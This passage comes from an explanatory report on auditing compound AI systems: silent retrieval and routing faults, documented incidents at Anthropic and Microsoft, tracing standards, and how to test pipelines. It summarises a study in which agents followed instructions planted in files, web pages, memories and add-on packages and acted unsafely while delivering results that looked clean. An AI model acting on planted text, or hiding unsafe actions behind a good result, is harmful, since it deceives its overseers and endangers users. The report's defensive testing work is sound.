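These findings don't directly measure the fallbacks at OpenAI and Anthropic, which start with one preferred model and switch only when a classifier fires, but the same discipline would apply to them. Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with two alternatives, both chosen before testing. One is to give everyone Opus, which would avoid Fable's extra risks but lose its extra abilities. The other is to use the stronger model without the classifiers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 doesn't include them, so Anthropic already has a model for this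 comparison. A fair test would measure harmful answers, wrongly switched requests and completed work for all three systems, on kinds of misuse not used to train the classifiers.

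## Why do ordinary faults in these parts go unnoticed?

Ordinary software faults can change what the assistant model receives, without an attacker or a decision by anyone. Paul and Nandy (2026) begin *Compound AI System Reliability* with a question-answering system that ran for eleven days before anyone noticed that its answers had become worse. Its F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, had fallen from 0.82 to 0.59.

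An index rebuild changed how the software normalised embeddings, which usually means scaling each one to length 1. As a result, about 40% of the documents in the top k were irrelevant, and the language model wrote confident answers from them. Every component still passed its health checks, which measured things like speed, error rate and uptime. The retriever passed because it was running and returned documents for every request.

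### How vector lengths can reorder a search

Many indexes rank documents by the dot product, which is the cosine formula without the division by the vectors' lengths. If a rebuild doesn't scale the vectors to length 1, the two measures can rank documents differently.

| Document | Vector | Length | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | (1.5, 2.6) | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

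Cosine similarity ranks A first, but the dot product ranks B first. For a request of length 1, the dot product is the cosine times the document's length, so B gets 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5. B would outrank A at any length above 1.6. If the rebuild had multiplied every document's vector by the same number, the order would not have changed, so the damage depends on how much the lengths vary.

The software raises no error, because it can sort 0.8 and 1.5 like any other numbers. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a simple range check would catch this particular fault if somebody thought to add one.

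Paul and Nandy describe the fault as a shift in cosine similarities but don't say which score the index used. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so missing scaling explains the case only if the index used a score that depends on length, such as the dot product. They also don't name the system or say how anyone discovered the problem.

A developer using current software could easily leave embedding vectors unscaled by mistake. Google's gemini-embedding-001 produces 3,072 numbers for each text by default, and developers can request fewer to save space. According to Agno's *Gemini Embedder*, a documentation page for an agent-building toolkit, Google requires developers to scale the shorter vectors themselves. Agno's component requests 1,536 numbers by default and passes them on unscaled. The page includes an example that adds the scaling, but a developer who omits it may see nothing wrong.

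### What 150 incidents have in common

Paul and Nandy collected 97 incident reports from 12 open-source projects and 53 anonymised reports from companies. Each incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. Two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes in five categories.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common failure mode, as a share of all 150 |
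|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Out-of-date or mismatched embeddings (10.7%) |
| Generation | 31 | Invented answers from poor context (8.0%) |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holding up other parts (6.7%) |
| Orchestration (deciding which part runs next) | 28 | Endless retries (6.0%) |
| Integration (passing data between parts) | 24 | Data of the wrong type (5.3%) |

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs that passed every health check. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

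Both figures for silent failures may be too low. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that serves language models, defines silent failures as those that return the normal success code. It argues that they are under-represented in issue trackers because most systems have no way to detect them. Paul and Nandy drew many of their reports from such trackers, and the average detection time can't include faults that nobody has found.

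Other collections also contain many silent failures, though they cover different kinds of systems. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 19 of 36 verifiable public AI incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed them rather than an alert. Most of those incidents caused serious harm, so they aren't a fair sample of everyday faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that at Microsoft, people rather than automated monitors detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in other services. The monitors for generative AI also gave more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%).

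*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) lists 22 incidents in one agent system in less than eight weeks. In each incident, every automated indicator looked normal for a time. The investigators looked for both the trigger of each fault and its "concealer", the missing check that kept it hidden.

Paul and Nandy's individual stories warrant some caution. In one, they report that a confidence threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programming languages, causing a test for exact equality to drop 23% of results. Both languages normally store these two values as the same 64-bit number, so the test couldn't have failed for that reason. The company incidents also came from only a few organisations.

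### Safeguards tested on a laboratory pipeline

Paul and Nandy tested safeguards on a pipeline they built with six parts, including a router, a retriever and a reranker. They introduced one fault for each of the 23 failure modes and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it does | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Cuts off a part that keeps failing | Failures spread to 89% fewer parts |
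| Quality gate | Scores what one part passes to the next | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Isolation | Gives each part its own memory and usage limits | Affected 64% fewer requests |
| Semantic validator | Checks that an output makes sense for the request | Caught 81% of errors that format checks missed |
| Typed interface | Rejects data of the wrong type | 92% fewer integration failures |

The quality gate matters most for retrieval. One such gate requires the retrieved documents to have a mean cosine similarity to the request above 0.62. It should catch a fault that lowers all the scores. But if it uses the index's own scores, it would miss the scaling fault in the example, which raises the top score from 0.8 to 1.5. It would also miss the help desk's original problem, because passages A and B score 0.96 and 0.936 even though the rule about identity checks is still absent.

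With three or more safeguards, the average recovery time fell by 71%, from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the comparison system had only basic monitoring and did not follow the standard practice of retrying failed calls at growing intervals. Silent failures in the incident reports took days to detect, so the laboratory faults were probably much easier to find than real ones.

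Paul and Nandy's conference slides make the evidence sound closer to everyday use than it is. They refer to "baseline deployments" and matched groups of incidents, but they state in their paper that they ran no experiments in live systems. They also write in the slides that one safeguard alone cuts recovery time by at most 40%, whereas in the paper 40% is the largest share of failure modes that any one safeguard addresses.

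### Requests and documents embedded by different models

The vectors for a request and a document can be meaningfully compared only if the same embedding model, or a compatible one, produced both. Paul and Nandy describe an incident at a company where a scheduled job rebuilt the index with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, while requests still went through the older text-embedding-ada-002. Both models output vectors of 1,536 numbers by default, so the search ran without an error. The mean similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and nine days passed before a user's complaint led to an investigation.

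This can happen even if the new model is as good as the old one. In the help desk's two-dimensional example, suppose the new model produces the same vectors as the old one, but rotated by 90 degrees. The lost-phone request moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8). If the passage vectors rotate too, every cosine stays the same. If the index keeps the old passage vectors, the scores change as follows.

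| Passage | Both from the same model | New request, old index |
|---|---|---|
| A: turning off two-step login | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| B: login codes on a new phone | 0.936 | −0.35 |
| C: confirming a caller's identity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| D: ordering printer toner | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The usual way to change models safely is to embed the whole collection again and rebuild the index, which can take a lot of time and computing. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) tested a method that needs less computing, which converts each new request's vector into the old model's arrangement. One version learns the best rotation from a small sample of texts embedded by both models. In the example, it would turn the request back by 90 degrees. In tests on text and image collections, the adapters recovered 95 to 99% of the search performance of a full rebuild.

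The remaining loss may be acceptable, but the operator has to measure it. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) notes that vector databases treat the embedding model as fixed, so the operator has to keep requests and documents compatible.

A mismatch can occur even with one model. Google's gemini-embedding-001 has separate settings for embedding documents and requests, but Agno's component applies a single setting to every call. If a developer uses one copy of the component for both jobs, it embeds the documents as though they were requests. This probably does less damage than mixing two models, but it doesn't produce an error either.

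### Missing text, old text and old thresholds

An embedding can also leave out part of a document. Google Cloud's *Get text embeddings* explains that a request with more than 20,000 tokens in total fails with an error. But if a single text has more than 2,048 tokens, the service silently drops the excess unless the developer changes a setting. Suppose the help desk embeds a 3,000-token policy as one passage, with the identity rule at the end. The embedding reflects only the first 2,048 tokens, so a search for that rule may not find the policy, although the index may still store its full text.

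An index is a copy, so it can go out of date. If the help desk adds an identity check to its login policy, the retriever keeps returning the old version until the software embeds the new one. If staff delete a policy from the wiki but its entry stays in the index, the agent can keep following the deleted rule. The old text is still on topic, so it gets a high score and passes a quality gate based on similarity.

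The similarity threshold can become wrong when the embedding model changes. Suppose the help desk discards any passage that scores below 0.62, a limit chosen for an earlier embedding model. It then correctly moves both requests and documents to a new model, which scores relevant passages around 0.55. The threshold now removes most of the useful passages, and the assistant model answers from memory. If the new model instead scored even unrelated texts around 0.70, the same threshold would remove almost nothing.

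### Four faults at Anthropic and Microsoft

Some of the best-documented production faults come from large companies. The table covers two in Anthropic's services and two in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files.

| Product | Fault | Known duration | Share affected | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Users |
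| Claude Code | Software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Not published | Users |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The audit log left out some access to files | At least 4 July to 17 August 2025 | Unknown | An outside researcher |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot read emails that a "confidential" label should have blocked | At least 21 January to 10 February 2026, when a fix was being released | Not disclosed | Customers |

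The Sonnet 4 fault was in the choice of server, not the choice of model. Some requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem much worse, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) places the 16% peak in one hour on 31 August.

According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many users because each user sends so many requests. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, a user who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of at least one failure. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the failures weren't random and some conversations went much worse than the average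 suggests.

The fault also depended on how a customer reached the model. At its peak it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon Bedrock, and it affected less than 0.0004% of requests through Google's cloud. A tester who used Google's service would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two other faults began in late August and produced different symptoms, which made the complaints harder to interpret. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. It has since said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

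The Claude Code fault shows that even much closer testing can miss a bad choice of context. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the software was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued to edit files and call tools with less and less record of why it had started, and users noticed forgetfulness and odd tool choices.

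The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change hid the fault in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it, and finding the cause took over a week. The fault was in the software around the model, and Anthropic's API was unaffected, so testing the same model through the API would not have revealed the fault.

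### When the label or the log is wrong

Access labels are meant to keep some documents away from the assistant model, however relevant they are. When software splits a document into passages for an index, it has to copy the label to each passage, and the label has to be checked at every search. If either step fails, the search can return a confidential passage that looks like any other.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a code error let Copilot pick up labelled messages in Sent Items and Drafts. These are a user's own folders, so the fault probably rarely showed people messages they couldn't already open, but companies had set a rule to keep that text out of Copilot altogether. The article notes that confidential messages normally end up in Sent Items, which makes that folder an obvious place to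 test.

TechInformed (2026) reported that Microsoft did not disclose when the defect began or how many organisations and emails it affected. The known dates therefore give only its minimum duration.

Labels can also have gaps by design. An earlier Microsoft notice about the same protection says it covers only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, and the preview version did not support alerts or audit records. An administrator who turned it on and tested a new email would see it work, while Copilot could still read a confidential email from 2024.

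The audit-log fault is more troubling for investigators, who need the log to find out what went wrong elsewhere. Copilot sometimes used a file without leaving a record in the log. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, a researcher at the security company Pistachio describes noticing the gap by chance while building a product that uses the log. Another security researcher had reported the gap about a year earlier, so the fault may have lasted far longer than the six weeks in the table.

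Microsoft classed the fault as "important" and fixed it, but told the researcher that it had no plans to inform customers. A company that checks its records from that period may wrongly conclude that nobody used Copilot to open a particular file, because the entry is missing. Pistachio sells security products and has an interest in publicity, but Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) also describes the gap as a serious problem for the log's credibility.

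### Faults that nobody complains about

Companies often learn of these faults from users, which is slow. Suppose the help desk's agent answers 400 requests a day, a fault spoils 5% of the answers, and one in 100 people who get a bad answer reports it. That makes 20 bad answers a day but, on average, only one report every five days. Somebody then has to recognise that the report is a sign of a new fault and not an ordinary mistake by the model.

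A fault that costs money is easier to spot. From 4 to 10 July 2026, according to LiteLLM, an error in its gateway software stopped some Claude Code sessions from reusing stored input. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) states that daily spending doubled or tripled for the customers who reported it, although the answers were unaffected.

Users are least likely to report a fault that makes the agent too permissive. If the search misses the rule about verifying identity and the agent switches off two-step login, the person who asked has got what they wanted. If that person is a stranger, the complaint has to come from the account's real owner, who may not notice until the stranger has used the account.

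## What would an end-to-end audit have to record and test?

A company that waits for complaints will find these faults late or never, so it has to look for them itself. An end-to-end audit examines the deployed pipeline's final behaviour and the choices each part makes. It begins with a list of the parts that are running.

### The inventory

The inventory lists each part with its version and settings, the team responsible for it, what its maker has disclosed about its training data, and everyone who can write to its inputs. An invented inventory for the help desk might look like this.

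| Part | Version and settings | Owner | Training data | Who can write to its inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Supplier's version, threshold 0.5, permitted models | Cloud team | Undisclosed | Anyone who sends a request |
| Embedding model | Version 2, 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1 | Search team | Partly disclosed | Wiki editors, anyone who sends a request |
| Document index | Built 3 November with embedding model version 2 | Search team | None | Wiki editors, anyone whose tickets the software indexes |
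| Reranker | Version, 50 passages in, 5 out | Search team | Partly disclosed | Same people as for the embedding model and index |
| Tool index | 300 descriptions, 5 returned | Cloud team | None | Tool suppliers |
| Assistant models | Exact versions, fallback rules | Cloud team | Partly disclosed | Everyone above |

Even this inventory can expose a fault. In the incident with two mismatched OpenAI embedding models, the entries for the index and the embedding model would have shown different models. But the software has to fill in the inventory itself, because a person typing it by hand would probably have entered the intended model in both places.

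Training data is the hardest column to fill. Kassem and colleagues suspected that training examples had taught a router to send harmful requests to the weaker model, but a customer of a hosted router usually can't check for such examples. "Undisclosed" is still a useful entry, because it marks a part that needs heavier testing. A version number may also be unhelpful if the router keeps changing, as ChatGPT's did when OpenAI trained it continuously. For such a router, the inventory needs a date and a fixed set of requests to send regularly to check whether the router's choices have changed.

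### A trace of the lost-phone request

The inventory describes the pipeline in general. To find out what happened to one request, an investigator needs that request's trace, including the passages each part rejected. The following trace is an invented example.

| Step | What the trace records |
|---|---|
| Router | Score 0.35, threshold 0.5, small model chosen |
| Query as embedded | The employee's exact words, embedding model version 2, vector length 1.00 |
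| Document search | Index of 3 November, 50 candidates scoring 0.96 to 0.71: A 1st (0.96), B 2nd (0.94), C 14th (0.80) |
| Reranker | A 1st (0.93), B 2nd (0.88), a page on ordering a new phone 5th (0.64), C 6th (0.63) |
| Cut at k = 5 | 45 passages dropped, C the highest of them |
| Tool search | 5 of 300 tools, including the one that switches off two-step login |
| Assistant model | Small model requested, small model answered, full input stored |
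| Action | Two-step login switched off, no identity check beforehand |

The trace shows that the model never received the identity rule, because C missed the cut by one place and a score difference of 0.01. An auditor could then search the other traces for safety rules that narrowly missed the cut.

A learned router's score of 0.35 does little to explain why it chose the small model. The trace also covers only the 50 candidates. If C had come 51st, it would not appear in the trace, and the auditor would have to score it directly against the request, using a saved copy of the index from that day.

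### What tracing standards record

OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common names for the records software keeps, so that monitoring tools from different companies can read them. It calls the record of one operation a span, and the spans for one request make up its trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes a span for retrieval. The name of the operation is the only field it requires in every case. It recommends recording k, but the query text and the returned documents, each with an identifier and a score, are opt-in. With the default settings, the help desk could record that a search took place but not what it looked for or found. The field for k is also easy to misread because its description calls it a "sampling setting", which in a language model normally limits the choice of the next word, not the number of documents.

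OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a registry of field names, lists retrieval and embeddings as operations but not reranking or routing, though developers can add their own names. The registry has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that answered, so a visible fallback like Anthropic's could show up in the trace. But these fields don't record the reason for a switch, and a dishonest gateway could supply a false name. The conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, so the gaps may close.

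OpenInference, a rival standard, comes closer to what an audit needs. Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* lists separate spans for retrievers, rerankers, safety filters and decisions. *RERANKER Spans* (2026) describes fields for the documents that enter the reranker, with their original scores, and for the reordered list it returns. Comparing the two lists would show that the reranker dropped C. According to Arize's *Span kinds*, a decision span holds the candidate options, the answers and their probabilities, which would suit a router.

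Arize maintains OpenInference and sells monitoring software that uses it, so its favourable comparison of OpenInference with OpenTelemetry isn't neutral. Its software converts OpenTelemetry records into its own format but leaves a record unclassified if it doesn't recognise the operation's name, so a custom "rerank" record might not appear where an auditor looks for it. Both standards only name the fields. A developer still has to make each part of the pipeline fill them in, and a hosted router may never expose its score.

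### Storage and privacy

Storage is cheap for the help desk. At 40 bytes for each candidate's identifier and scores, 50 candidates take up about 2 kilobytes per request, or about 0.3 gigabytes a year at 400 requests a day. Storing the full text of all 50 passages, at 1,500 bytes each, raises the total to about 11 gigabytes a year. Storage would be a real expense for a service with 100 million requests a day, which would need 0.2 terabytes a day for the identifiers and scores and 7.5 for the full text.

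Storing identifiers instead of text saves most of the space, but an identifier is useful only if the company keeps the version of the passage it referred to. If somebody edits the identity policy in December, a trace from November has to lead to the November wording.

Protecting privacy is harder because traces can contain sensitive text. OpenTelemetry warns that query text may contain sensitive information and that messages sent to a model are likely to. Partly for this reason, an older version of its guidance, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required software that captures prompts and answers to let operators turn the capture off. A full trace also holds a second copy of whatever the retriever found. If the trace store has looser access rules than the wiki, people could read confidential documents there that they can't open in the wiki. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic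 conventions* rightly notes that a standard can describe how to record such content, but the company must decide whether to keep, redact or restrict it.

Keeping full text for only a random 1% of requests works badly for rare failures. If a fault affects three requests a year, the sample has about a 3% chance of including any of them. It is probably better to keep identifiers, scores, thresholds and model names for every request, and full text for a short time with tightly restricted access. The company can keep the text longer after a serious action, such as a login change.

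The log also needs testing, as the gaps in Copilot's audit log showed. An auditor could have the agent open 100 known files in different ways and then count the log entries.

### Testing each part and each boundary

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published voluntary guidance on testing whole applications. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) separates output testing, which treats the application as a black box, from component testing, which looks inside it. A tester can run a component in isolation or compare the application with and without that component. IMDA recommends component tests even when the outputs look fine, because an application can give the right answer after retrieving irrelevant documents.

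For a retriever and reranker tested alone, average relevance is the wrong measure of safety. The help desk could write 200 requests that each need a particular safety rule and count how often that rule reaches the top five:

rule recall = requests where the needed rule reaches the model / requests that need a rule

If the pipeline delivers the rule in 188 of 200 requests, rule recall is 94%, and the other 12 requests are listed for someone to fix. The audit also needs to count the risky tools shown in tool searches and measure recall and precision separately for safety routers.

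Many of the silent faults arose between parts that each worked. Boundary tests check that request and document vectors come from the same model, that the vectors have length 1 if the index requires it, and that a similarity threshold still suits the current embedding model. One test page can cover several boundaries. For example, an auditor could add a wiki page about borrowing the office telescope, a subject no other page mentions, and label it confidential. A search about telescopes should return the page to people who may read it and to nobody else, and should stop returning it after the auditor deletes it. If the page is very long and mentions the telescope only at the end, a failed search can also reveal that the embedding service dropped the excess text.

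### Testing the whole pipeline

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, July 2026) adapts the Starter Kit for systems that include agents. It recommends that testers access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and stored memories, but in an isolated copy so that tests can't change real accounts. Testers should also allow for tools that return malformed output or stop working.

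Singapore AISI recommends measuring the steps an agent takes as well as the outcome. If an agent has a fixed workflow, testers can check the exact sequence of tool calls. For an open-ended agent, that check would penalise harmless detours, so the institute prefers milestones, such as whether a file ended up in the right state. The help desk needs a test between these two, because its agent may look for instructions in any order but the identity check has to succeed before the login change.

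The guidance suggests naming, when setting pass marks, some failures that are unacceptable however good the average is. One example would be switching off a stranger's two-step login. A single such failure would block release until somebody fixed the cause and reran the test. Where no absolute limit makes sense, testers can compare the system with its earlier version or with human performance.

Some of this is already common practice in Singapore. Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore opens for scrutiny its ‘starter kit’ for generative AI apps* (2025) reports that IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. More than 30 companies took part, and the pilot produced 17 worked cases. In one, the testing firm Resaro checked summaries written by an anti-money-laundering assistant, using 400 samples, a quarter of which contained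 deliberate errors such as missing values. IMDA also worked with Singapore Airlines on Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, which tests a product that uses retrieval. The pilot's successor accepts only testers who can distinguish a test of the underlying model from a test of the application, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF sandbox overview*.

The Starter Kit's list of common components includes the knowledge base, the filters, the system prompt and the model. Routers aren't listed and would have to come under "other app components". Singapore AISI mentions component tests mainly as a way to find out why a system has underperformed. Testing components only after a system underperforms is risky for safety, because a tester who sees nothing wrong in the output has no reason to look further.

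### Unsafe runs with a good result

*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a tester would miss. The study combined five language models with four harnesses, the software around a model that manages its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Each of the 20 combinations ran the same 328 office tasks, each with one planted risk, for example in a file, a web page or a stored memory. The study checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it did anything unsafe.

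| Runs | Number |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6,560 |
| Unsafe | 4,461 |
| Unsafe, but the agent completed the task | 4,344 |
| Unsafe, with no evidence in the delivered result | 818 |
| Of those 818, the agent completed the task | 810 |
| Of those 810, evidence in a tool call, an outside contact or a change of stored state | 649 |

A tester who read only the delivered work would have had no reason to fail those 810 runs, nearly one in five of the unsafe runs. In the other 3,643, about 82%, the delivered result contained some evidence, so reading outputs carefully is still useful. The overall unsafe rate of 68% comes from runs with deliberately planted risks, so it isn't an estimate of the rate in everyday use. Zhou and colleagues used a set of rules to assign the evidence to stages and didn't check those assignments against blind human judgement, so the 818 is approximate.

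The study also shows why a trace matters even when a test goes well, since an agent can pass by resisting the planted text or by never opening the file. The researchers recorded signs that the agent had met or recognised the risk. The unsafe rate rose from 68.0% to 75.75% when they excluded inconclusive runs and safe runs without such signs. Similarly, a help desk that planted a false policy as a test and saw no harm would need to know whether the retriever had returned it.

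The route also mattered. Text hidden in an add-on package of instructions led to unsafe behaviour in 98.66% of the runs counted this way, compared with 46.53% when it came through an outside tool service. Those runs involved different tasks, but the gap between routes still averaged about 41 percentage points across 66 cases matched by task, method of persuasion and intended harm. Each combination ran each case only once, so part of that gap is chance. An audit should still test every entry in the inventory's last column, not just the easiest one.

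### Replaying a request with one choice changed

A trace shows that passage C was missing, but not that its absence caused the harm, since the small model might have ignored the rule anyway. In a replay test, the auditor checks this by taking a recorded request, replacing one part's choice and rerunning everything after it. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers vary. The results below are invented.

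| What the auditor changes | Harmful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Passage C takes the place of the fifth passage | 1 |
| An unrelated passage takes the place of the fifth passage | 15 |
| The large model replaces the small one | 4 |

The third row is a control for the fact that adding C also pushes out the fifth passage. Losing that passage made little difference. The missing rule mattered here, because supplying it prevented 15 of the 16 harmful runs.

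The quality of a replay depends on what the company has kept. The auditor needs the old index, the same version of the model (which its supplier may have withdrawn) and an isolated copy of the tools. The parts of the pipeline after the change also have to run live, because the agent may decide to search again and would then need new results rather than the recorded ones. OpenAI's replays of Codex tasks didn't include a live retriever.

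In the last row of the table, changing the model prevented 12 of the 16 harmful runs, and supplying the rule prevented 15. These counts add up to more than 16 because either change would have prevented most of the harm, so the auditor can't divide it into a share for the reranker and a share for the router.

### Two safe changes that are dangerous together

The opposite problem is worse for testers. Suppose the help desk plans to replace both its index and its assistant model. The new index uses shorter chunks and no longer returns the identity rule for the lost-phone request. The old model asks for identification whatever its documents contain. The new one follows its documents more closely, which is usually an improvement. The table shows invented rates at which the agent switches off two-step login without checking identity.

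| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old index (returns the rule) | 1% | 1% |
| New index (misses the rule) | 1% | 30% |

The search team tests the new index with the current model and finds no increase in harm. The cloud team tests the new model with the current index and also finds none. Both release their changes, and the rate goes to 30%. Statisticians call the unexpected part an interaction. If h is the harm rate, with the index named first and the model second:

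interaction = h(new, new) − h(new, old) − h(old, new) + h(old, old)

= 30% − 1% − 1% + 1% = 29 percentage points

Neither change adds anything by itself, so the whole 29-point increase comes from the combination. The order of release doesn't show which change is responsible either, because the increase appears with whichever change is released second. Splitting the 29 points equally between them would only be a convention. The help desk can remove the problem by undoing either change.

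A test of rule recall would have flagged the new index before release, even though the effect was not visible with the old model. That is a good reason to test components separately, but such a test works only if someone has listed the rule. Testing the exact combination that will go live is more reliable.

Testing every combination soon becomes a lot of work, since five parts with two versions each make 32 combinations. Six well-chosen combinations can include every pair of versions from different parts, but they could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular versions run together. The company should also test any combination it might fall back to in an emergency, such as the new index with last month's model.

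Zhou and colleagues found signs of interaction between harness and model in real systems. OpenClaw had the lowest unsafe rate with three of the five models, and Hermes had the lowest with the other two, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study treated each harness as a unit, so it can't show whether retrieval within the harness played a part.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the help desk runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

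(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate still possible | Failures a year at 146,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 8,760 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2,190 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 1,095 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 146 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 15 |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort where the risk is higher. These numbers are sensible for finding common faults, but a system that passes all 50 prompts could still fail on one request in 17.

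A footnote in the Starter Kit underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, putting the number at roughly 10,000. That many prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing such a failure. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 prompts, and a 99.99% chance takes about 92,000. The correct figures strengthen the footnote's broader point that brute-force testing for rare failures is impractical.

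The formula assumes independent tests, and tests of a retriever often aren't. Asking the lost-phone question 1,000 times tests the assistant model 1,000 times but the retriever only once, because it returns the same passages each time. Rewordings of the question are better but still related. Zhou and colleagues had this problem because their 328 cases came from 76 original tasks, and they calculated their margins of error by resampling the tasks instead of the runs. A common approximation shows the size of the effect:

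effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

m is the average number of cases per task, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes are within a task, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 328 cases, m = 4.3 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the effective number of cases is about 120. If no case failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.5%, compared with 0.9% if all 328 cases were independent.

### Testing rare selections on purpose

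In the earlier example, where 0.1% of requests got bad context, a tester sampling at random needed about 7,500 requests for a roughly 95% chance of seeing harm. A tester who supplies the bad context deliberately needs six runs, because 40% of such runs lead to harm and the chance that all six are harmless is 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

Six runs show that the danger exists but not how often it arises. The auditor can measure the frequency separately by running a year of stored requests through the retriever and reranker and counting how often a needed rule is missing. This costs little because it doesn't use the expensive assistant model. If a needed rule is missing in 146 of 146,000 requests (0.1%), and a longer series of forced tests finds harm in 40% of cases where the rule is missing, the estimated harm rate is 0.1% × 40% = 0.04% of all requests.

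It is hard to know which contexts to force. Auditors can start with the company's own policies, where every rule that limits an action is a candidate for removal from the context. They can use traces to find rules that ranked just below the cutoff, and research on attacks to design tests with planted pages. These sources will miss some cases, so some random testing of the whole pipeline is still worthwhile.

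### Retesting after a change

A new index or router changes what the pipeline selects, so earlier results for the whole system may no longer hold, even if the assistant model is the same. A single new wiki page can also affect requests its author never had in mind.

The company can limit repeat testing by running 2,000 stored requests through the old and new versions of the search and comparing what the model would receive. If the input is identical for 1,940 of them, the earlier results for those still stand, and only the other 60 need new runs with the assistant model. Raising the router threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 likewise affects only requests that score between the two, so the auditor can run just those on the small model. This shortcut works less well for agents that write their own searches, because one different result early on can change every later step.

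Singapore AISI recommends keeping regression sets, which are fixed collections of tests that a team reruns after each change, and agreeing in advance what result should trigger a wider review. A fixed set becomes outdated as rules are added. If the help desk adds a rule about company laptops in January, tests written in November won't cover it, so whoever adds a rule should add a test for it the same day. Teams also tend to adjust k and the thresholds until the familiar tests pass. Keeping a few test requests hidden from the search team would guard against that.

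## Who has the access to audit the whole system, and who is required to?

The help desk's staff can write tests and keep traces, but they can't look inside a router that belongs to their cloud provider. Auditing the whole pipeline takes access that several companies hold separately, and few rules require them to share it.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the process in which components affect one another through a series of inputs and outputs. A component cascade is the build-up of effects as one part's output becomes the next part's input. A stakeholder cascade is the same chain described in terms of the people and companies that control its parts.

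Their hypothetical example is a company chatbot for mental health support. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside company's classifier labels all this a crisis, a language model writes a reply to match, and a remark about a stressful day ends up as a formal report. Each part may have worked as its maker intended, so testing the parts separately could easily miss the problem.

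### What each company can see

The table shows what parts of the lost-phone request the help desk's three suppliers, its own company and the employee could see. However, contracts may forbid the suppliers from storing or reading the request.

| Party | Could see | Controls | Normally can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The request and the router's score | Router | The passages that the search finds later |
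| Search vendor | The texts sent for embedding and reranking, and their scores | Embedding model, reranker | Which model answers and what it does |
| AI laboratory | The finished input and the reply | Assistant models | Rejected passages, the router's score |
| Help desk's company | Its documents and settings, and whatever the suppliers return | Index, k, thresholds | Suppliers' training data and internal changes |
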